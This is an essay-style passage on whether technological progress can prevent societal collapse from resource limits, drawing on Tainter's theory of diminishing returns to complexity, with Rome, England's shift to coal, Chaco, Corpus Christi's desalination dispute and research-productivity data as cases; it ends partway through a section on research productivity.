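# Whether technological progress can be relied on to prevent societal collapse from resource limits

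## What it means to rely on technology against resource limits

Economists have long asked whether technological progress can keep societies from collapsing when they run short of resources, and ecologists, archaeologists and decision theorists have since taken up the question. A resource limit is a bound on a finite stock such as oil, on a renewable flow such as timber, or on the environment's capacity to absorb waste. People have met such limits many times and have often overcome them with new techniques, such as digging deeper, burning a different fuel, or doing the same job with less. Many economists expect this to continue, but many ecologists doubt it. Some scholars of past civilisations also worry that a society may lose its ability to solve problems well before it runs out of resources.

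People on both sides of the debate use its main terms loosely. "Collapse" can mean a bad decade or the end of cities. Someone who "relies on technology" may be predicting that it will prevent collapse, gambling that it will, or describing a predicament in which society depends on it.

### What counts as collapse

Most later writers start from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity means the number and variety of a society's parts, roles and institutions, and of the arrangements that hold them together. A level is "established" if the society had been at it, or moving towards it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore excludes the Carolingian Empire, whose end he treats as a failed attempt at empire building. "Rapid"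 means within a few decades at most, and he calls smaller or slower losses weakness and decline. The signs of collapse include less specialised work, weaker central control, less trade and communication between a centre and its outskirts, and a smaller territory under one government. Energy use usually falls a long way too, because roles and institutions take energy to maintain.

A recession is much less severe than a collapse. Output and employment fall for months or a few years, but courts, ministries and power stations keep working. In *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, the ecologists Cumming and Peterson (2017) set four conditions for a collapse: the system loses the actors and components that defined it, the loss happens within about a generation, it is substantial, and its consequences last longer than a generation. They note that in the 2008 financial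 crash, imports and exports fell by more than 10% in over 90% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Trade recovered within a few years, so the crash doesn't meet the condition about lasting consequences. Detroit's population fell from about 2 million in 1950 to about 700,000 in 2013, which was too slow to meet the condition about speed, so it was a decline, although people have often called it a collapse.

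Cumming and Peterson reasonably leave complexity out of their definition of collapse because researchers often cannot measure it. They also mention the proposal that Byzantium saved itself by simplifying, which would be a case of lost complexity without collapse.

How bad the worst case is depends a good deal on whether one means collapse, mass death or extinction. In *Climate Endgame*, a study of worst-case warming, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) define societal collapse as involving political fragmentation or state failure together with a fast and lasting loss of capital, and they note that it can lead to mass death. They define separately the loss of 10% of the world's population, the loss of 25%, and extinction, the most extreme outcome, though they concede that the percentages are partly arbitrary. A region can collapse while the world's population grows. Collapse also doesn't have to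 be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is about a different danger, distinguishes a collapse from which survivors could rebuild, even if slowly, from one that destroys the conditions for rebuilding.

The philosopher Daniel Steel and his co-authors object to Tainter's definition of collapse as a loss of complexity. In *A forward-looking approach to climate change and the risk of societal collapse*, Steel, Phillips and colleagues (2024) define collapse as a loss, difficult to reverse, of a society's capacity to meet basic needs such as food, housing and physical security. By this definition, an empire that breaks up into working states has not collapsed, even though it has lost complexity. In a shorter essay, *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo add that the end of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century was a collapse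 by the usual definition, and that most people would celebrate it. They apply the same reasoning to the Classic Maya. Scholars agree that the divine kings had largely gone by about 1000 CE, but not on whether Maya society collapsed. For Steel and his co-authors, that depends on whether the population fell because people died of hunger, disease and war or because they left for somewhere better.

They also object to the requirement that collapse be fast. Historians usually say the fall of the Western Roman Empire took more than two centuries, which is hard to reconcile with "a few decades", and Rome is one of Tainter's main cases. His definition is still more useful for questions about resources, because a shortage would directly constrain complexity and energy use. But collapse in Tainter's sense doesn't necessarily leave people worse off, so anyone who argues that a limit will cause it still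 needs to explain who would suffer, and how much.

### Limits and how technology loosens them

Oil is the standard example of a limited stock, since it does not refill on any timescale that matters to its users. Producers take the most accessible deposits first, so, as Tainter points out in *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006), continued extraction yields less and less per unit of effort. For fuels, the energy obtained per unit of energy spent keeps falling. The limit therefore raises costs long before the oil runs out.

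A renewable resource such as a fish population can be harvested indefinitely if the catch doesn't exceed the population's yearly surplus. If fishing fleets take more, the breeding stock shrinks, and so does the next year's surplus. Growth beyond what the resource base can sustain is called overshoot. It can look like prosperity for a while, because the catch stays high as the stock falls. Off Newfoundland, the spawning stock of cod fell 99% from its earlier level, according to Cumming and Peterson.

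Carbon dioxide illustrates the limit on how much waste the environment can absorb. Oceans and forests take up part of what people emit, and the rest accumulates in the air. Kemp and colleagues put warming by 2100 at about 2.1 °C even if governments met all the long-term pledges they had made at the time of writing. They also report signs that the natural sinks are weakening, so the capacity to absorb emissions may be shrinking. When ore becomes scarce, its price rises, which rewards anyone who finds an alternative. But nobody owns the atmosphere, so polluters pay nothing to emit carbon dioxide, and lack that incentive, unless a government charges them.

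Technology can loosen these limits in several ways:

- **Reaching poorer deposits.** Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing opened up shale oil that drillers had passed over for decades.
- **Using less per unit of service.** An LED lamp gives the light of a filament bulb for a small fraction of the electricity.
- **Substitution**, which means replacing a scarce input with another material, with equipment or with knowledge. Glass fibre took over from copper in long-distance telephone lines.
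- **Recycling.** Melting down scrap aluminium takes roughly a twentieth of the energy needed to make the metal from ore.
- **Cleaning up.** Scrubbers in power stations strip sulphur dioxide from the smoke before it leaves the chimney.

A technique that helps with one limit may do nothing for another, or make it worse. Shale drilling increased the amount of oil people can extract, and so the amount of carbon they can put into the air. Desalination lets a coastal town get fresh water without relying on rivers, but it uses a lot of electricity and produces salty waste. Economists call a technique a backstop technology if it can supply a needed service almost without limit at some higher cost. Desalination comes close to this for fresh water on a coast, as long as there is enough energy.

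Costs can also rise as a threat grows, as Steel and colleagues illustrate with a seawall. A two-metre wall needs a broader base than a one-metre wall, so it takes more than twice the material and bigger cranes to lift it. People may then settle behind the wall because it looks safe, which makes a breach more damaging. They suggest that mangroves may protect some coasts more simply and for longer. Rising cost is therefore a feature of particular techniques, and how common it is across all techniques is an empirical question.

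### Three meanings of "rely"

Someone who says that society can rely on technology may mean only that they expect progress to be enough. That is a forecast, and it can be judged by the evidence about invention, prices and resources.

Planning as though technological progress will be enough is a choice made today, such as approving a factory or going without a reserve. Whether that choice is wise depends on how likely progress is to fall short and how much harm would result if it did.

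A society can also rely on technology in the sense of depending on it, meaning that it cannot survive without further progress. This can be true whatever its members believe or have decided.

Relying on a technology means making plans that depend on it, which is different from expecting it to arrive. Suppose a town takes all its water from an aquifer, and pumps it so much faster than rain refills it that the wells will run dry in twenty years. Engineers think cheap desalination will arrive within fifteen years, and one councillor puts the chance at 90%. She still votes against a large new housing estate, because if desalination doesn't arrive, the town will have thousands more people and no water for them. Another councillor thinks desalination is unlikely to arrive in time, but he relies on it anyway by voting for the estate, because the building jobs come now and a later council will have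 to deal with the water problem.

The town does not yet depend on desalination. It could cut its pumping to the rate at which the aquifer refills, and live more modestly. Once the estate and a few others like it are built, it will no longer have that option. Planning on a technique can thus create dependence on it, and a dependent town has no fallback if its engineers turn out to be wrong.

Corpus Christi, on the coast of South Texas, had a similar experience with reservoirs instead of the aquifer. According to The Texas Tribune's *Corpus Christi desalination costs soared during water crisis* (2026), a committee of industrial companies and public officials presented a plan in 2018 to make the city "drought proof". The largest water users would pay the city to build the state's first seawater desalination plant, and a consultant told the council in a slide presentation that industry "can justify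 expansion". A five-year drought followed. By the spring of 2026, the city was projected to be months away from an emergency in which customers would have to cut their water use by a quarter.

On 1 September 2026 the Corpus Christi council voted five to three against a desalination plant that would have cost almost a billion dollars, a year after an earlier rejection. DeGuzman (2026), in *Corpus Christi again rejects desalination plant*, reports that the project had all its permits and its design was about 60% complete, and that opponents objected to the price and to the salty discharge into the bay. Rain had lifted the reservoirs from 15% to 48% of capacity. Projections still showed an emergency in the autumn of 2028, and the plant could have opened in 2030.

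Desalination plants have run elsewhere for decades, but Corpus Christi could not agree about the money for one or its effect on the bay. Even if the city had voted yes, the water would have arrived about two years after the projected emergency. Relying on technology therefore means assuming that someone will invent the technique, that its users can afford it and build it in time, and that the neighbours will accept it. A water shortage in one city is far from collapse, and Corpus Christi has a state government that offers loans, while a whole civilisation has no outside lender.

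### The dispute since Malthus

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that unchecked population grows by multiplication while the food supply grows only by addition, so hunger, disease or restraint must hold numbers down. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that Britain owed its industrial lead to cheap coal and would lose that lead to other countries as deeper mines made coal more expensive. He thought more efficient engines would make the problem worse, because cheaper steam power would find so many new uses that the country would burn more coal in total. Britain went on to feed a far larger population, and oil and gas later replaced coal for many uses. Robert Costanza (1993), an ecological economist, reports in *Beyond the Limits* that technological optimists, who expect new technology to remove resource limits as they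 arise, consider Malthus refuted. Sceptics answer that his predictions have not come true yet for the whole world, and that many parts of it are already in a Malthusian trap.

Costanza dates the modern debate from *Scarcity and Growth*, a 1963 book by the economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse. The debate became public in 1972 with *The Limits to Growth*, in which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues used a computer model called World3 to project population, industry, resources and pollution. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) summarises the book's message as being that the world economy tends to stop growing and collapse under a combination of scarcer resources, overpopulation and pollution. The Arab oil embargo came a year after the book and made the subject urgent. Critics complained that World3 had no explicit prices, assumed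 ultimate limits and gave no estimate of its statistical uncertainty. For economists such as Robert Solow and William Nordhaus, the main issue was prices and substitution. In their view, when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, users economise and investors look for a replacement, until perhaps a backstop technology puts a ceiling on the price. Costanza thought the real difference between the two sides was what they assumed about limits before they began to calculate, and that quarrelling over the model missed this.

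Three positions in this dispute are specific enough to test. Tainter holds that societies become vulnerable to collapse as they lose problem-solving capacity, the ability to find, pay for and carry out solutions to new difficulties. Costanza holds that relying on future technology is a risky bet, because losing it would be a disaster that no later invention could repair. Others hold that since nobody knows whether technology will suffice, societies should pay for resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock, keep essential functions going and recover. Tainter's *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience* (2014) holds that resilience requires a reserve of problem-solving capacity.

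## Collapse as a loss of problem-solving capacity

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter explains collapse in terms of costs and benefits. People add officials, soldiers, canals and laws to their society to solve problems, and each addition tends to cost more and achieve less than the one before. Eventually they have little left over for emergencies and little reason to keep supporting the society, and it breaks up after a setback it would once have survived. Tainter told the podcast The Great Simplification that he got the idea in 1983 while reading an economic account of how animals forage. Once an animal has eaten the easy berries on a bush, it gets less and less for its effort, and at some point it does better to leave. Tainter thought people might give up on a complex society for much the same reason.

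### Why shortage alone explains little

Archaeologists and historians have blamed shortages of soil, water, timber or food for the end of many societies, including Old Kingdom Egypt, the Indus Valley cities, Mycenaean Greece and Rome. Tainter accepts that no society can stay complex once its resources have shrunk far enough, but he questions why a society would fail to cope during the long period before that. A complex society has granaries, tax collectors, a chain of command and workers it can move around, and one of their main uses is coping with bad harvests. Anyone who says that a shortage destroyed such a society must suppose either that its officials saw the trouble coming and did nothing, which would be odd, or that they acted and failed, which would still need explaining.

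The same shortage can also have opposite results. The historian J. Donald Hughes counts deforestation among the causes of Rome's fall, while the economic historian Richard Wilkinson argues that deforestation helped bring about England's Industrial Revolution. One study of the Hohokam, who farmed the Arizona desert with irrigation canals, attributed both a collapse in one period and an increase in complexity in another to a worsening environment. Something besides the shortage must have determined the outcome.

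Tainter says the same about sudden disasters, but one of his examples is weak. He points out that Ireland kept its social and political order through the potato blight of the 1840s. But Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom, and Tainter argues later in the book that a society cannot collapse while a stronger power is there to govern it.

Tainter accepts that a shortage can be too large or too fast for even sensible officials to overcome. But he says that showing this would require figures on climate, population, crop yields, the needs of the state and its ability to adapt, which nobody studying collapse had systematically gathered. He most respects accounts that combine environmental and political causes. The archaeologist Robert McC. Adams traced how strong governments in ancient Mesopotamia irrigated heavily and had some years of very good harvests, until salty groundwater rose and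 ruined the fields. By then the canals were too elaborate for villagers to repair on their own, so farming failed when the government weakened. Tainter calls this one of the best explanations of collapse, though he still wants to know why rulers miscalculate at some times and not at others.

### From solving problems to falling returns

Tainter's own explanation has seven steps:

1. Societies last by solving problems.
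2. Their solutions usually make them more complex.
3. Complexity costs energy, and a more complex society costs more per person.
4. People use the cheapest solutions first.
5. The marginal return on complexity, which is the extra benefit from one more unit of investment in it, therefore falls after a certain point.
6. The society's reserves shrink, and its members become less willing to support it.
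7. Sooner or later a shock arrives that the society could once have survived and now cannot.

Tainter tries to treat states as problem solvers without depending on a particular theory of why they arose. Some scholars think they arose to protect the property of the rich, and others think they arose to coordinate work everyone needed. Calling states problem solvers may sound flattering to rulers, but even a state that exists to guard the rich has to solve the problem of guarding them, and somebody has to pay for it.

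To show how complex a society can become, he borrows a comparison from the anthropologist Julian Steward. Early anthropologists listed between 3,000 and 6,000 cultural elements among the native peoples of western North America. The American forces that landed at Casablanca in the Second World War brought more than 500,000 types of object. People had to make, store, count and repair all of them, and before fossil fuels, nearly all the energy for such work came from food.

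Larger groups take more work to organise, partly because the amount of communication grows much faster than the group. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and a hundred people can form 4,950. A hierarchy reduces the number of conversations, but the group then has to feed its managers.

Tainter thinks that societies organise in the same order as they mine, taking the easy gains first, so part-time leaders come before full-time ones and general administrators before specialists. Societies also rarely drop a solution once they have it. A free grain ration may win a ruler gratitude in its first year, but after a generation people see it as the least they are owed, and the ruler keeps paying for it only to avoid a riot.

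Tainter supports the claim about falling returns with modern figures, including some on patents and research. American dairy farmers' output fell from about 31 pounds of milk per hour of work in 1850 to about 25 in 1910, because they had begun milking through the winter and had to meet stricter hygiene rules. Between 1914 and 1967, the Royal Navy's capital ships fell from 542 to 114, while Admiralty officials rose from 4,366 to 33,574. C. Northcote Parkinson, who compiled the naval figures, blamed the growth in officials on self-serving bureaucrats. Tainter doubts this, since private firms in several countries also came to employ more administrators per production worker.

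These examples are less decisive than they look because they leave out improvements in the milk and the ships. Customers in 1910 were getting cleaner milk, and could get it in winter, which pounds per hour doesn't measure. A count of ships leaves out how much more each ship could do by 1967. Tainter concedes that he chose his examples to illustrate a tendency and that they don't fully describe any modern economy.

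### The curve of costs and benefits

Tainter illustrates his argument with a curve that plots the total benefit to society against the level of complexity. The curve rises steeply, flattens, peaks and then falls. The invented numbers below follow the same shape. Each unit of complexity costs 10, in the same units as the benefits.

| Units of complexity | Total benefit | Extra benefit from the last unit | Total cost | Left over |
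|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 45 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| 4 | 60 | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 70 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 6 | 75 | 5 | 60 | 15 |
| 7 | 65 | −10 | 70 | −5 |
| 8 | 45 | −20 | 80 | −35 |

Up to three units, each addition brings more than the last. Tainter marks three units as the first important point on his curve because the marginal return falls beyond it. From three to six units, the society still gains from growing, but he expects an uneasy period, with rising taxes, noticeable inflation, quarrels over whether to keep growing, and people trying out new religions and ways of life.

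Total benefit peaks at six units. Beyond that, extra complexity does harm, for example when taxes are so heavy that farmers produce less. At eight units people get the same benefit of 45 that they had at three, but put in 80 instead of 30. A province could be much better off if it broke away and ran itself more simply, and Tainter thinks rapid disintegration is likely around this point.

The last column shows why the danger begins earlier. Suppose withstanding an invasion takes a surplus of 18. The society has that much left over at four or five units, but not at six, when total benefit is highest. A society can therefore become less safe while its total benefit is still rising.

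Tainter argues that governments keep adding complexity even after its returns diminish, because new problems keep coming and each needs a response. Hunter-gatherers who run short can split up and move away, but farmers in a crowded country usually have nowhere to go, so they have to organise more. A new source of energy or a productive invention can raise returns again. In the ancient world the new energy usually came from conquest, because a conqueror could take other people's stored wealth and then their harvests. Tainter expects returns to diminish again after each such gain.

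### Rome

Rome's conquests at first more than paid for themselves. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of the king of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. The annexation of the kingdom of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state's budget to 200 million sesterces, and after Pompey conquered Syria it reached 340 million. But the Romans could plunder a province only once, and afterwards they had to garrison and govern it for centuries. They also ran out of neighbours worth conquering, since the Germans were poor and the Persians were strong. After Augustus gave up on expansion, the empire depended mainly on its yearly harvest.

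That income covered normal years, but the government had few ways to raise extra money in emergencies, because it rarely borrowed and could not easily raise tax rates. Emperors found it easier to put less silver in the coins. Nero began doing this in AD 64. The denarius, the coin used to pay the army, averaged about 92% silver in his reign, about 76% under Marcus Aurelius a century later, and 58% under Septimius Severus soon after. In the 260s, the coin that had largely replaced it contained less than 5%. Tainter describes this as taxing the future to pay for the present, because the inflation came after the emperor had spent the money.

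Under Marcus Aurelius, plague and war hit a Roman state with thin reserves. The plague broke out in 165 or 166, lasted about fifteen years and killed up to a quarter or a third of the people in some areas, while Germanic tribes attacked in the north. Marcus spent the 675 million denarii his predecessor had left in the treasury, auctioned off imperial valuables, imposed new taxes and debased the coinage again. Between 235 and 284 the empire nearly broke up, with at least 27 recognised emperors in fifty years, along with civil wars, invasions and another plague.

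Diocletian, who took power in 284, and later Constantine saved the empire by greatly enlarging its army and government. They expanded the army from just over 300,000 before the crisis to between 500,000 and 600,000, and may have doubled the civil service. Prices were out of control by then. A measure of wheat that cost half a denarius in the second century had an official price of 100 denarii in 301 and sold in Egypt for over 10,000 in 338. The state took taxes in goods or bullion to avoid being paid in its own coins.

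Landowners owed the new taxes whether or not they farmed their land, and when an owner gave up, officials often passed the bill to the neighbours. Small farmers could not build up a reserve, so one bad harvest meant debt or hunger, and many became tenants of richer men. By the 360s and 370s, between a third and a half of the farmland in some provinces lay abandoned. Tainter thinks the empire was now using up its capital, meaning the land and the people who worked it. Some of these people welcomed the invaders. In 378, miners in the Balkans went over to the Visigoths as a group.

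He shows that the empire had become weaker by comparing its later defeats and invasions with earlier ones. In the third century BC Rome survived disastrous defeats by Hannibal. Its defeat at Adrianople in 378 was smaller relative to the size of the state, but left it gravely weakened. The invasions of the early 400s were also smaller than ones the emperors had beaten in the late 200s. The last western emperor fell in 476. North Africa became more prosperous under its new Vandal rulers, then declined again when the emperor Justinian reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes.

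Tainter took his numbers mostly from historians writing between the 1920s and the 1970s, and some of the bleakest parts of their account have not held up. Archaeologists have since found busy, prosperous villages from the later Roman Empire in parts of Syria and North Africa, so land abandonment was probably less widespread than tax laws and complaints suggest.

The eastern half of the empire is also a problem for Tainter's argument. It had the same reforms and similar taxes, but it outlived the West by almost a thousand years. Tainter attributes this to the East being richer and easier to defend. The western government had about a third of the eastern budget and a northern frontier more than twice as long. He takes this to mean that complexity was still worthwhile in the East. But it could equally mean that wealth and geography determined which half survived, and that the administrative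 burden was secondary.

### England's move from wood to coal

England's shortage of wood had a very different result, which Tainter describes by drawing on Wilkinson's work. Population rose strongly around 1300, around 1600 and again in the late eighteenth century, and each time people cleared more woodland for fields and burned more of what remained. When wood became too scarce to heat homes, cook food and supply workshops, they slowly and reluctantly turned to coal. Coal was dirty, and it cost more to extract than wood cost to gather for the same amount of heat. It was also found in fewer places than trees, so the English had to build a new system for moving it.

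Britain's shift to coal was unplanned, and each step dealt with a shortage or nuisance left by an earlier one. Miners used up the shallow seams and dug deeper, until groundwater flooded the mines and engineers developed the steam engine to pump it out. Britain built canals and steam railways partly because horses were eating crops from land that could have fed people. Together, these steps gave Britain far more energy than its forests ever could have.

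For a long time, though, England would have appeared to be in decline. A seventeenth-century observer would have seen the country moving from a good fuel to a worse one and working harder for the same heat, as Tainter's theory predicts of a society past its peak. Tainter allows that the gains from a new energy source may be delayed, but this makes his theory hard to use as a warning. If returns can fall for generations before a much larger rise, an observer cannot tell from the fall alone whether a society resembles fourth-century Rome or seventeenth-century England.

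Coal also raises a doubt about the claim that people use the cheapest solutions first. They use the cheapest solutions they know about and can carry out. Deep coal was expensive before steam pumps and railways and cheap afterwards, so a better solution came later than a worse one. Tainter's argument works best where the set of possible solutions is more or less fixed, but invention adds new solutions, and sometimes a new one is among the cheapest.

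Technological progress can also run into falling returns within a single machine. If engineers improve a steam engine so that it turns 2% of the coal's heat into work instead of 1%, it burns half as much coal for the same work. Going from 20% to 21% saves less than 5%. Improvements to the steam engine therefore fit Tainter's curve of diminishing returns, but the curve doesn't show when a comparable invention will appear.

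### Can anyone measure it?

Tainter admits that nobody can test his theory quantitatively on ancient societies, because they didn't keep the necessary records. He instead examines whether it helps make sense of three collapses: those of Rome, the Maya of the southern lowlands, and the society centred on Chaco Canyon in New Mexico. Modellers have since written versions of the theory as equations, but they would need the same missing measurements to test the equations against a real society.

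Measuring the benefits is difficult even with modern data. For American health care, Tainter divides life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health. Life expectancy rose from 59.7 years in 1930 to 74.5 in 1982, while health spending rose from 3.3% of income to 10.5%, so his index falls by more than half. But people would live for several decades with no medicine at all, and the index counts those years as a benefit of medicine. It also measures the average return, whereas his theory is about the marginal return.

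Tainter concludes that the Roman emperors of the fourth century got nothing more for their money when they paid for a far larger army to hold roughly the same frontier. That is true compared with the empire's own past, but Diocletian could not have bought second-century security at second-century prices. Without the larger army, the West might have fallen well over a hundred years earlier, so the extra soldiers may have been well worth the money. Costs may have risen because Rome's enemies had become more dangerous, rather than because Rome had used up its cheap solutions.

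Tainter defines declining marginal returns so broadly that they are hard to separate from other causes of collapse. Returns can decline because costs rise while benefits stay level or rise more slowly, or because benefits fall while costs stay level or rise. A plague, a drought or a stronger enemy would produce at least one of these conditions. Tainter sees this breadth as a strength because it lets him absorb rival explanations. But a theory that fits almost any failing society is less useful for explaining why a particular one failed. It also explains little about timing. On Tainter's account, the return on Rome's empire had passed its peak by the time of Augustus, nearly five centuries before the empire ended.

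Tainter's choice of cases adds to the problem, because all three societies collapsed. To find out how dangerous falling returns are, one would also have to count the societies that had them and survived. Tainter does discuss some of these, and explains their survival by arguing that a society can collapse only where there is a power vacuum. If it has strong neighbours, one of them takes it over when it weakens, and complexity continues under the neighbour's rule. This is his second explanation for why the eastern empire did not collapse, since Persia would have absorbed the territory. It also means that he can explain both survival and collapse without knowing how large the returns were in either case.

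### Climate, rulers and survivals

Chaco is Tainter's best answer to people who blame collapse on climate. Its communities shared food across a dry basin where rain might fall on one valley and miss the next. This worked well at first, because communities with good harvests could help those with poor ones. As more communities joined, the newcomers were increasingly similar to existing members, so each added less protection, while the network took more resources to run. The Chacoans then began a large building programme, and they left when a severe drought came in the twelfth century. Tainter argues that drought alone can't explain their departure, because they had coped with earlier droughts.

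This is the right kind of evidence because it compares how one society met similar trouble at two different times, but it depends on the droughts having been similar. Since Tainter wrote, lake sediments and cave deposits have pointed to severe droughts in the ninth century, when many of the southern Maya cities were failing. A drought much worse than any before could have defeated a society whose solutions were working as well as ever. Tainter would reply that the Maya's reserves also mattered, and he cites evidence that their health and nutrition had been getting worse. Both explanations can be partly right, and their relative importance probably varies from one collapse to another.

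Another objection is that rulers are the problem, because they take too much or block a remedy. Luke Kemp, lead author of *Climate Endgame*, makes rulers central in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). The book includes 324 case studies of states that fell apart, according to its entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Publishers Weekly's review says Kemp describes "diminishing returns on extraction", in which members of the elite compete for a limited number of high positions and their rivalry produces coups and rebellions. Tainter attributes falling returns to problems getting harder to solve, whereas Kemp attributes them to the people in charge taking more from a society that they are also making unstable.

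Tainter answered an older version of this argument in 1988. He argued that exploitation and bad government are normal in complex societies, so they cannot explain a rare event like collapse. He also thought that rulers' reputations depend largely on luck, because almost any policy seems to work when returns are rising and every ruler looks incompetent when they are falling. His reply has force against Penguin's summary of Kemp's book, which blames inequality, extractive institutions, corruption and over-expansion in every case, since most empires had all of these in their best centuries too. It is weaker against what Kemp told The Great Simplification (2025), which was that settlements often begin fairly equal, become more unequal over time, and turn unstable once inequality is high. Because inequality grows in this account, it can explain why collapse comes late.

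Kemp also gives examples of complexity without much hierarchy. Mohenjo-daro, in the Indus Valley, may have had 40,000 inhabitants and shows no sign of central rulers. Teotihuacan, in Mexico, seems to have had a revolt, after which the city carried on but evidence of rulers disappears and the houses become surprisingly equal. If Kemp reads these sites correctly, some of what people contribute to a complex society supports an elite and solves no problems for anyone else, so they could stop contributing that part without losing the complexity.

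Tainter's own account of Rome contains evidence for Kemp's emphasis on elites. Influential landowners got officials to undervalue their estates, which shifted their share of the tax onto everyone else. When labour was short, landlords bribed vagrants to join the army so that they could keep their own workers. The government passed laws against powerful men who sheltered peasants from the tax collector, but the laws failed. Sharing the tax more fairly would have required no new knowledge and hardly any new institutions, but the landowners who would have paid more were strong enough to prevent it. In this case, the power of elites explains more than the idea that Rome had run out of affordable solutions.

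Other scholars question whether "collapse" is a useful word, because so much survives. Latin, Roman law and the Church carried on after 476, and the first Germanic kings in Italy and Gaul kept much of the Roman administration. Many historians prefer to call the period a transformation. Tainter replies that art and literature may well outlast a political collapse. He thinks collapse could even be a reasonable way to economise for people who were getting little in return for their taxes.

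Collapse cannot be assumed to do people little harm, since the southern Maya lowlands lost most of their population. Tainter's only answer is that the loss may not have coincided with the collapse. He does expect a modern collapse to kill enormous numbers of people, because most people in an industrial country cannot grow their own food.

### Two lessons for relying on technology

One could conclude from England's switch from wood to coal that resource limits do not constrain a society as long as its people can keep solving problems. The English had used up much of their woodland, but that mattered less than whether they could dig and transport coal and pump water out of the mines. On this view, a society should above all protect what it needs to solve problems, such as skills, spare capital and research, and worry less about how much of any one material is left.

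Rome's history suggests that a society's ability to solve problems can decline. The emperors after Marcus Aurelius kept trying to solve the empire's problems, and Diocletian's reforms were as energetic as any in its history. Those reforms worked for about a century, but they did so by using up resources that later governments would need. A society in that position may be about to fail despite a long record of overcoming shortages, so that record isn't enough reason to presume that progress will continue.

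Modern countries are closer to England than to Rome in their capacity for research and their access to energy. Rome lived on farming, which left little to spend on research, and Tainter thinks that sustained invention was very rare before modern times. England had coal, while Rome had no comparable source of energy that it knew how to use. But modern countries also have large and expensive organisations, and Tainter doubts that anyone can find a substitute for organisation in the way that plastic can replace wood. Computers may make organisation cheaper, though he expects those savings to shrink as well.

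For Tainter, lasting success requires either problem-solving that brings steady returns or an assured supply of energy to support solutions that require more and more resources. Tainter (1996) argues in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* that, over long periods, systems of problem-solving either need growing energy subsidies or collapse. He does not oppose technology, and in 1988 he wanted research into new energy sources to have the highest priority, even if people had to accept a lower standard of living for a time to pay for it.

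A government that plans on an energy source nobody has yet developed does not have an "assured" supply, and is relying on technology in just the way the sceptics warn against. The type of energy also matters, since burning more coal would support social complexity while using up the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide.

In his later work, Tainter accepts that a society can also survive by simplifying, with Byzantium as his main example. After losing its richest provinces in the seventh century, it began giving its soldiers land in place of part of their cash pay. In 1988 he had doubted that a modern state could simplify alone. He argued that economic and military strength go together, so a country that chose to shrink its economy would in effect be disarming while its rivals did not.

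## Whether solving problems is getting harder

Tainter's account of collapse depends on the premise that each further effort to solve problems tends to bring a smaller gain. Innovation might be the exception, because an invention can make a solution much cheaper, as steam pumps did for draining deep coal mines. But if research also brings smaller and smaller gains, modern societies are less well protected from collapse than their record suggests. Economists still disagree about whether the gains from research are shrinking, although they have far better data on this than anyone has on Rome.

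### Tainter's evidence from medicine and patents

Tainter's best-known modern example is American health care, where his ratio of life expectancy to spending fell by more than half between 1930 and 1982. In his 2006 article, Tainter attributes the fall to medicine having first cured the diseases that were cheapest to cure. The basic research behind penicillin, for example, cost no more than $20,000. The remaining illnesses cost more to cure, and each cure adds less to average life expectancy.

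He may be right about the diseases, but his ratio would have fallen almost regardless of what doctors achieved. Health care's share of income tripled, so life expectancy would also have had to triple, to about 190 years, to keep the ratio level. The ratio also does not measure medicine's success in relieving pain or restoring sight.

A fairer test compares extra years of life with extra effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports that American life expectancy rose by about 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by 1.8 years per decade after 1950. Health spending grew faster in the later period, so the marginal return probably did fall, as Tainter says. This comparison needs some caution because much of the early gain came from clean water and better food, which health spending doesn't include.

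Tainter later helped to test the premise on invention in general. In *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation*, Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010) used US Patent and Trademark Office records to examine whether innovation was likely to stay as productive as it had been. Many economists and politicians assume it will when they expect innovation to deal with climate change and scarce resources. Strumsky and colleagues found that the number of patents per inventor, their measure of productivity, fell from the 1970s to the 2000s as the teams behind each patent grew. They concluded that the optimistic view may be unwarranted.

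Patents per inventor can fall even if problems aren't getting harder. If three people sign a patent that two would have signed before, the number falls by a third, whether the cause is a harder problem, cheaper communication or more generous credit for junior colleagues. Benjamin Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, gives a reason to suspect that problems are getting harder. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything, so they train for longer, specialise more narrowly and need more partners. Jones drew six predictions from this idea and found support for all of them in data on individual inventors, who have been getting older by the time of their first patent.

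### Research effort and research productivity

Bloom and colleagues start from an accounting identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If chips improve by 35% a year and 1,000 people work on them, each researcher accounts for 0.035 percentage points of growth. If 2,000 people later achieve the same 35%, research productivity has halved. Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so the figure also reflects spending on laboratories and equipment.

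Many models of economic growth assumed that research productivity stays constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth for ever. *Draft for comment: Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay for the Roots of Progress website, points out that on this assumption the few gentleman scientists and kitchen-table inventors of two centuries ago could have sustained the growth of their day on their own. By the same logic, the 23-fold rise in American research effort since the 1930s should have raised growth 23-fold, to about 35% a year. Instead, total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, has grown at a steady or slightly falling rate.

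Bloom and colleagues then made the same calculation for particular fields, in case the national figures were misleading. Some of their results are below.

| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
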